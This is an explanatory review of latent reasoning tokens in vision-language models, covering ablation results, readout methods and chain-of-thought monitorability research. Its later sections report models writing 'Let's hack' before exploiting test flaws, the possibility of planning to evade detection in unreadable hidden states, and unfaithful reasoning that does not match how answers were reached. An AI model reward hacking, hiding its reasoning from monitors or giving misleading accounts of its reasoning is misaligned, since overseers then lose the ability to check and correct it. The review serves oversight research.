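*CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what Render-of-Thought's tokens contribute. Accuracy was 43% with the model's own tokens, 42% with tokens from another problem, and 43% with the same constant vectors every time. Removing the tokens or replacing them with random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to 1%.

The model needs suitable vectors in those positions, but they don't have to relate to the current problem. The 1% score is also far below the base model's score with bare answers, so removing the tokens must disrupt the model as well as take away computation. Similarly, Monet's supervised version failed on some tests when zeros replaced its tokens but still worked with tokens from an unrelated image.

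In effect, Render-of-Thought's tokens work like pause tokens that the model was trained with. Wang and colleagues noticed that the tokens become almost identical after a certain point, and suggested that the earlier ones contain the core of the reasoning. The swap replaced the early tokens too, which counts against their suggestion.

Wei and colleagues found the opposite problem in DLR, whose latent tokens come from a fixed list of codes. A decoder could recover intermediate reasoning from the codes, but removing them lowered accuracy only from 53% to 51%.

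Their own method, CALR, trains the latent tokens to carry content and the model to use that content at the same time. It also produces 32 latent tokens. During training, a frozen copy of the model must answer from those tokens without seeing the question, and a frozen text-reading model must recover the written solution from them. The final model can see the question, but training sometimes hides it so that the model must answer from the latent tokens alone, as with LIVR's temporary mask.

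With Qwen3-VL-4B, CALR scored 63.8% on GSM8K-Aug, 26 points more than Render-of-Thought. Swapping in another problem's tokens cut its accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, even though the question was still visible. This is strong evidence that the answer depends on what the tokens contain.

CALR also compares parallel and sequential generation. The model first learns to produce all 32 tokens at once, then to produce them in four blocks of eight, each building on the earlier blocks. The second stage raised accuracy on GSM8K-Aug from 52.4% to 63.8%, but on MultiArith only from 98.1% to 99.7%, where there was little room to improve. It also doubled the number of training steps for the part that generates the tokens, so the gains may not come entirely from sequential generation.

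CALR's gain is much larger than those of AnchorSim, ReaLVR and CVRR, which fits the idea that relying on hidden computation helps most when a problem needs several steps. But written reasoning still scores 17 points higher on GSM8K-Aug and 37 points higher on GSM-Hard, and all the evidence about CALR comes from its developers. Its test problems contain no images. If a question included a picture and training hid only the text, the model could still use the image directly, so CALR's training would have to hide the image as well.

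## What can people inspect when no image is produced?

In a latent block, a reviewer sees vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of a picture or a sentence. Researchers can translate a vector into nearby words, matching image patches, depth maps or sketches, which give clues to what it contains. These translations don't show whether the answer depended on the vector. To test that, researchers still have to replace the vector and check whether the answer changes.

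### One misread label

Suppose someone photographs a kitchen shelf and asks a model when the jam expires. The label reads "03/2027", but the model answers "08/2027". It may have looked at a different jar, mistaken a blurred 3 for an 8, or read the date correctly but written it incorrectly in the answer.

If the model had used a zoom tool, the record would include the cropped image. A reviewer could see whether the crop contains the jam and whether the digit is legible, but not which digit the model read. A written description, such as "the jam label reads 08/2027", would show that the mistake happened before the final answer, though the model could still have taken the date from the wrong jar.

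With a latent block, the reviewer has the surrounding text and perhaps eight vectors of several thousand numbers each. Ordinary text logs would not include the vectors. The model computes them without sampling, so someone who has the model, the photograph and the text can usually regenerate them, but a customer who uses the model through a company's website can't.

### Visible steps can also mislead

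A saved crop shows which part of the image the model requested, but the model may not have used it to reach its answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, a 2025 paper, found that the models it evaluated made little use of the visual information in their reasoning steps. That information was often insufficient to support the answer and sometimes irrelevant to it.

Checking the final answer does not show whether the model looked at the right part of the image. If a model is asked for the date on a jam label, crops a jar of pickles instead, and still gives the correct date, it must have found the date elsewhere or guessed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) introduces ViEBench, a benchmark that catches such cases by scoring the answer and the image region separately. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) examines what three tool-using models do after a crop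 misses its target. In the example above, a faithful model should describe the pickles and not claim to have read the jam label in that crop. The paper presents its results as evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

Sentences have the same weakness, since a model can write a justification for an answer it reached in another way. But some sentences do affect the answer. When Li, Chen and colleagues altered CapImagine's descriptions to support a wrong conclusion, most of its answers became wrong. Unlike a vector, even an unfaithful crop or sentence gives the reviewer a specific claim to check against the photograph.

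### Nearby words and matching patches

The simplest readout, called the logit lens, passes a vector through the model's output layer and lists the most probable words. If "08" ranked first for one of the latent tokens, the reviewer would have a clue to investigate.

However, the output layer predicts the next word, which may differ from what the vector represents. *LatentLens* (2026) describes an image patch for which its own method returns "couch" and the logit lens returns "potato". The logit lens also often produces punctuation, word fragments and unrelated Chinese characters. LatentLens instead finds the most similar vectors among those a language model computed for words in real sentences. On images of printed text, its best matches were exactly the words in the image.

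That is encouraging for the jam label, but these examples come from patches of an input image. A latent visual token comes from the top of the model, after training that pushed it away from predicting words and towards an image feature, so a method that works on input patches may not work on latent tokens.

A reviewer could also compare the latent token with the photograph's patches and highlight the closest. This suits LVR, which was trained to reproduce such patches. But even a vector of random noise has a closest patch, and in the matching test by Viveiros and colleagues, the closest target was rarely the correct one. The tokens in current models are also so similar across images that a readout may return nearly the same words for every photograph. If "08" ranks first for the jam, the reviewer should check whether it also ranks first for a picture of a bicycle.

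### Attention maps

An attention map colours each patch of an image by how strongly the model attends to it. In one example from Qin and colleagues, the base model attended to only part of the relevant area and answered wrongly, while CoVT attended to more of it and answered correctly. They also found that the hidden states at CoVT's answer words were more similar to the image features than the base model's were.

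In the jam example, an attention map could suggest which jar the model examined, but not whether it read a 3 or an 8. ReaLVR attended to the relevant region just as strongly when its answer was wrong as when it was right. A map drawn from the answer words also misses visual information that reaches the answer through the question's hidden states. Park and colleagues found that those states hold nearly everything the model needs.

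### Turning tokens back into pictures

CoVT can decode its latent tokens into object outlines, depth maps and edge maps on request. In one depth example from Qin and colleagues, an outline locates a marked point on a face, and the depth map shows the face as closer to the camera than its surroundings.

Much of the detail in these pictures comes from the specialist models' features, not from the tokens. The edge map is the clearest case. If $F(p)$ is the feature vector from PIDINet, the edge-finding model, at location $p$, and $T_i$ is an edge token, then

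$$\hat E_i(p) = T_i \cdot F(p).$$

The edge token applies the same weights at every location, so it cannot place an edge in one spot and not another. If the edge map of the jam label shows a sharp 3, that shape comes from PIDINet's features, and CoVT may still have misread the 3 as an 8. A segmentation token is more informative because its mask might show that the token selected the wrong jar.

A reviewer could test where the detail comes from by keeping the tokens and supplying features from a different photograph. If the new photograph's edges came out equally sharp, the tokens did not contain the original photograph's edges.

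A decoded picture also doesn't show that the answer depended on it. Qin and colleagues use an example with two clearly outlined boxes to explain why adding edge tokens raised accuracy on depth questions by 2.4 points. But the same change lowered accuracy on distance questions by 2.0 points, and the overall score on that benchmark, CV-Bench, fell from 80.0% to 79.8%. Aswal and colleagues, who studied text models, found similar readable patterns in control models that lacked the mechanism the patterns were supposed to reveal.

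Qin and colleagues also trained one version with no latent tokens and another with 16 empty ones. On HRBench4K, these scored 68.6% and 68.1%, while the version with tokens trained on visual targets scored 72.9%. On V*, the first two both scored 77.5% and the third scored 78.0%. Training the tokens on visual targets therefore seems to help on some benchmarks. But because the versions were trained separately, comparing their scores can't show whether any one answer depended on the depth map that a reviewer sees.

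### What Latent Sketchpad's drawings reveal

*Latent Sketchpad* (2025) adds two parts to a vision-language model. The Vision Head generates a full set of image features at each visual step, using earlier images and the features it has already produced for the current image. A separate Sketch Decoder turns these features into a drawing. The decoder was trained on Quick, Draw!, a collection of 50 million sketches in 345 categories.

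They tested the system on 500 mazes, where it alternated between writing and generating visual features. The layout stayed correct in about 99% of the drawings. This mostly requires copying the walls, start and goal from the original image. Finding a route is harder:

| Model | Valid route in the drawings | Correct written moves | Correct moves without the Vision Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 75.6% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
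| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.6% | 53.0% | 52.6% |

If the first two columns cover the same mazes, Qwen must have drawn a valid route but written the wrong moves for at least 68 of them. A reviewer who saw only the drawings would have thought those answers were correct.

The accuracy gains are small. Gemma solved 11 more mazes and Qwen two more. The visual steps helped GPT-4o more, raising its score from 8.6% to 12.4%, even though the Vision Head was trained on Qwen's hidden states. This suggests the features contain some usable spatial information. On larger 6-by-6 mazes, Gemma's score rose only from 8% to 10%, and Qwen did not clearly generalise.

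The drawings would be a poor guide to the jam label, because arrows and digits come out less clearly than the layout, as the developers acknowledge. A smudged digit could mean that the model's reading was uncertain, or only that the decoder draws digits badly. A decoder that has learned to draw clean shapes might also turn an ambiguous vector into a clear 8. The decoder would need retraining for methods such as Mirage, which compress an image into four averaged vectors.

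### Can people read the hidden steps of text models?

The most encouraging evidence comes from arithmetic. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and CODI, each trained on two small language models. They first checked whether the models needed their latent tokens. On logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without them, so the researchers looked for readable solutions only in arithmetic.

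In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the hidden states, the top words included 30, 40 and 70, the results of the three steps in the expected solution.

To test this on many problems, the researchers searched for the numbers in a known solution among the ten most probable words at each position, working backwards from the answer. They found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. Solutions from other problems matched only 2% to 8% of the time, even when the researchers counted the best of five.

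The search could use numbers from the question, which is reasonable because the model can attend to them too, but this makes the test easier. A one-step problem would pass automatically, since the question supplies both numbers and the result is the answer. Without numbers from the question, the success rate fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models. The vectors usually contained intermediate results, not whole equations. The researchers also found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of the cases where the model answered incorrectly, so a readable solution is not always the one the model followed.

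A second method doesn't require a known solution. It takes the most probable whole number at each latent token, finds a calculation that could have produced it, and tests that calculation by changing a number in the question. For example, if Carmen's crosswords took 11 minutes each instead of 10, the 30 should become 33. For Coconut on GPT-2, this produced a verified solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. Results were much worse for Coconut on a larger Llama model, and for wrong answers, which reviewers most need to understand.

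These checks change the question rather than editing the vectors directly. They show that the latent tokens respond to the problem as expected, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the answer depends on the solutions they recover. They also warn that the tokens may be readable only because both methods trained them on written solutions.

### Detecting a fault without reading every step

A reviewer may not need the full reasoning to detect a particular fault. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared how well monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint. The hint was a remark in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and it always gave the correct answer. They counted an answer as hint-driven only if the model would have answered differently without the hint.

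One study fine-tuned four versions of a 1-billion-parameter model until they relied heavily on hints. One version answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in latent tokens. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to recover the written step behind each latent token. Some monitors read text, which for the latent models included words recovered by the logit lens. Others, called probes, were small classifiers that used the model's hidden states at the answer.

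The table gives results on problems outside the monitors' training sets. Each score is the probability that a monitor rates an answer driven by a hint as more suspicious than one that was not, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model's reasoning | Maths, text | Maths, probe | Social questions, text | Social questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Written | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
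| CODI | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

In maths, the probe did well with every kind of reasoning. Written reasoning helped the text monitor a little because it often contradicted a hint-driven answer. On the original maths problems, the answer conflicted with the last written calculation in 79% of hint-driven cases and 4% of other cases. For question answering, where the model could easily write a plausible case for the hinted answer, the figures were 26% and 7%.

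Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. But the results for social questions show that probes can be unreliable. The score of SIM-CoT's probe fell by 0.25 on new questions, to near chance. SIM-CoT's own decoder was no help on question answering either, because it turned every latent token into an uninformative phrase beginning with "People". A probe also needs labelled examples of the fault, so it can't replace a record in which a reviewer could notice something unexpected.

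### What may not carry over to images

Both studies used small text models that had learned from written solutions. An intermediate result such as 30 is often a single vocabulary entry, so it is easy to find with the logit lens. The outline of a torn jigsaw piece has no such entry, and there may be no agreed list of correct visual steps to search for. The jam label is one of the easier visual cases because its content is text.

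Dilgren and Wiegreffe also looked only at tasks that required the latent tokens. Most of the visual models tested so far barely need their latent tokens, so a reviewer who recovers "08" from one might wrongly treat it as the reason for the answer.

Changing the input and predicting the effect should also work with latent tokens. A researcher could edit the label from 03 to 05 and see whether the readout changes with it. When Xiao and colleagues edited images in other ways, LVR's tokens hardly changed, so no readout of them would have shown the edits. If a readout did change, the researcher could insert the edited photo's latent tokens while the model processed the original photo, to see whether the answer changed too.

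### The argument for keeping reasoning visible

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning gives people a rare opportunity to oversee AI systems. The argument depends on a constraint that latent tokens remove. An ordinary transformer can return the result of a full pass to its bottom layer only as a word, so long chains of reasoning must pass through text, which people can usually understand.

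Researchers from several AI companies and research institutes expect the most serious harms to require long reasoning, such as planning to evade detection. Monitors have already flagged models writing phrases like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Latent reasoning would remove the need to write such reasoning down, and the researchers recommend that developers consider the loss of this evidence before adopting a new architecture.

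One reply is that models already compute a great deal that they never write down. Korbak and colleagues agree that written reasoning is incomplete, and warn that a model could do harmful reasoning in its hidden states while its text looks harmless. They argue that monitoring this text is still worthwhile, even if imperfect, especially for tasks too hard to complete without writing.

A vision-language model can read the digits on a jam label within its ordinary layers, without writing down any intermediate steps. Replacing a crop with a latent block therefore removes a useful record, but the model's computation didn't have to pass through that record. The argument applies more strongly to a long maze or a series of rotations, where latent tokens could hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to write.

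*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of loss in DiffusionGemma, a Google text model that refines a whole passage over many rounds and passes vectors between them. The paper uses a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculations that passes through no readable state. DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 28.6 times that of the ordinary model it is based on if people can't read the vectors, but only 1.1 times if they can.

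The researchers then restricted each vector to a mixture of its eight most probable words, and the model performed as well as before. This is stronger evidence than a readout alone, because the model had to work from the simplified version. Not all of those words were meaningful, but the most probable ones were mostly guesses at the final text. Engels and colleagues also found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as the ordinary model. They caution that its design pushes the vectors towards word embeddings, and that future latent models may be harder to read.

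By the same measure, Mirage's four sequential latent tokens make the longest unreadable chain about five times as long as the base model's, while LIVR's parallel tokens don't lengthen it.

### Do ignored tokens hide less?

If a model ignores its latent tokens, a reviewer who can't read them misses little about its answer. Training that makes the tokens affect the answer sometimes increases what the reviewer misses, but not always.

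Suppose the model wrongly answers "08/2027" regardless of which vectors fill the latent block. Reading those vectors would not explain the mistake, so the reviewer loses little by being unable to read them. But the misreading happened in other hidden states that are just as hard to read, so the model is no more transparent. A crop of the image could still have helped, even if the model ignored it, because the reviewer could have seen that the digit was blurred.

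Training a model to rely more on its hidden tokens most clearly reduces visibility when the tokens replace reasoning the model would otherwise have written down. Among the visual methods, AnchorSim comes closest to this, because its training makes answers depend more on the tokens without constraining what they contain. But its answers remained about as sensitive to the written reasoning as before, so the tokens may have replaced computation in other hidden states instead.

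The base model's visual processing was already hidden, but CVRR makes the answer depend completely on one set of hidden states. This gives researchers a single place to look for the visual information, which could make inspection easier.

Training can also make tokens both influential and readable. CALR does this for text by requiring that a frozen model can recover the written solution from the tokens. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) similarly proposes training a second model to translate hidden reasoning into text that people can monitor. The translation would need its own tests, since a decoder can produce a fluent solution that omits other information in the vectors.

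That risk could grow with further training. Engels and colleagues warn that large amounts of reinforcement learning on final answers could make hidden states harder to read, and Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether their probes would still work after it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers two measures of written reasoning that would help track the change. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. Researchers could apply both to a visual model's text before and after training that makes its latent tokens affect its answers. If coverage fell while accuracy held steady, the model would have moved some of its reasoning out of the text that reviewers can read.
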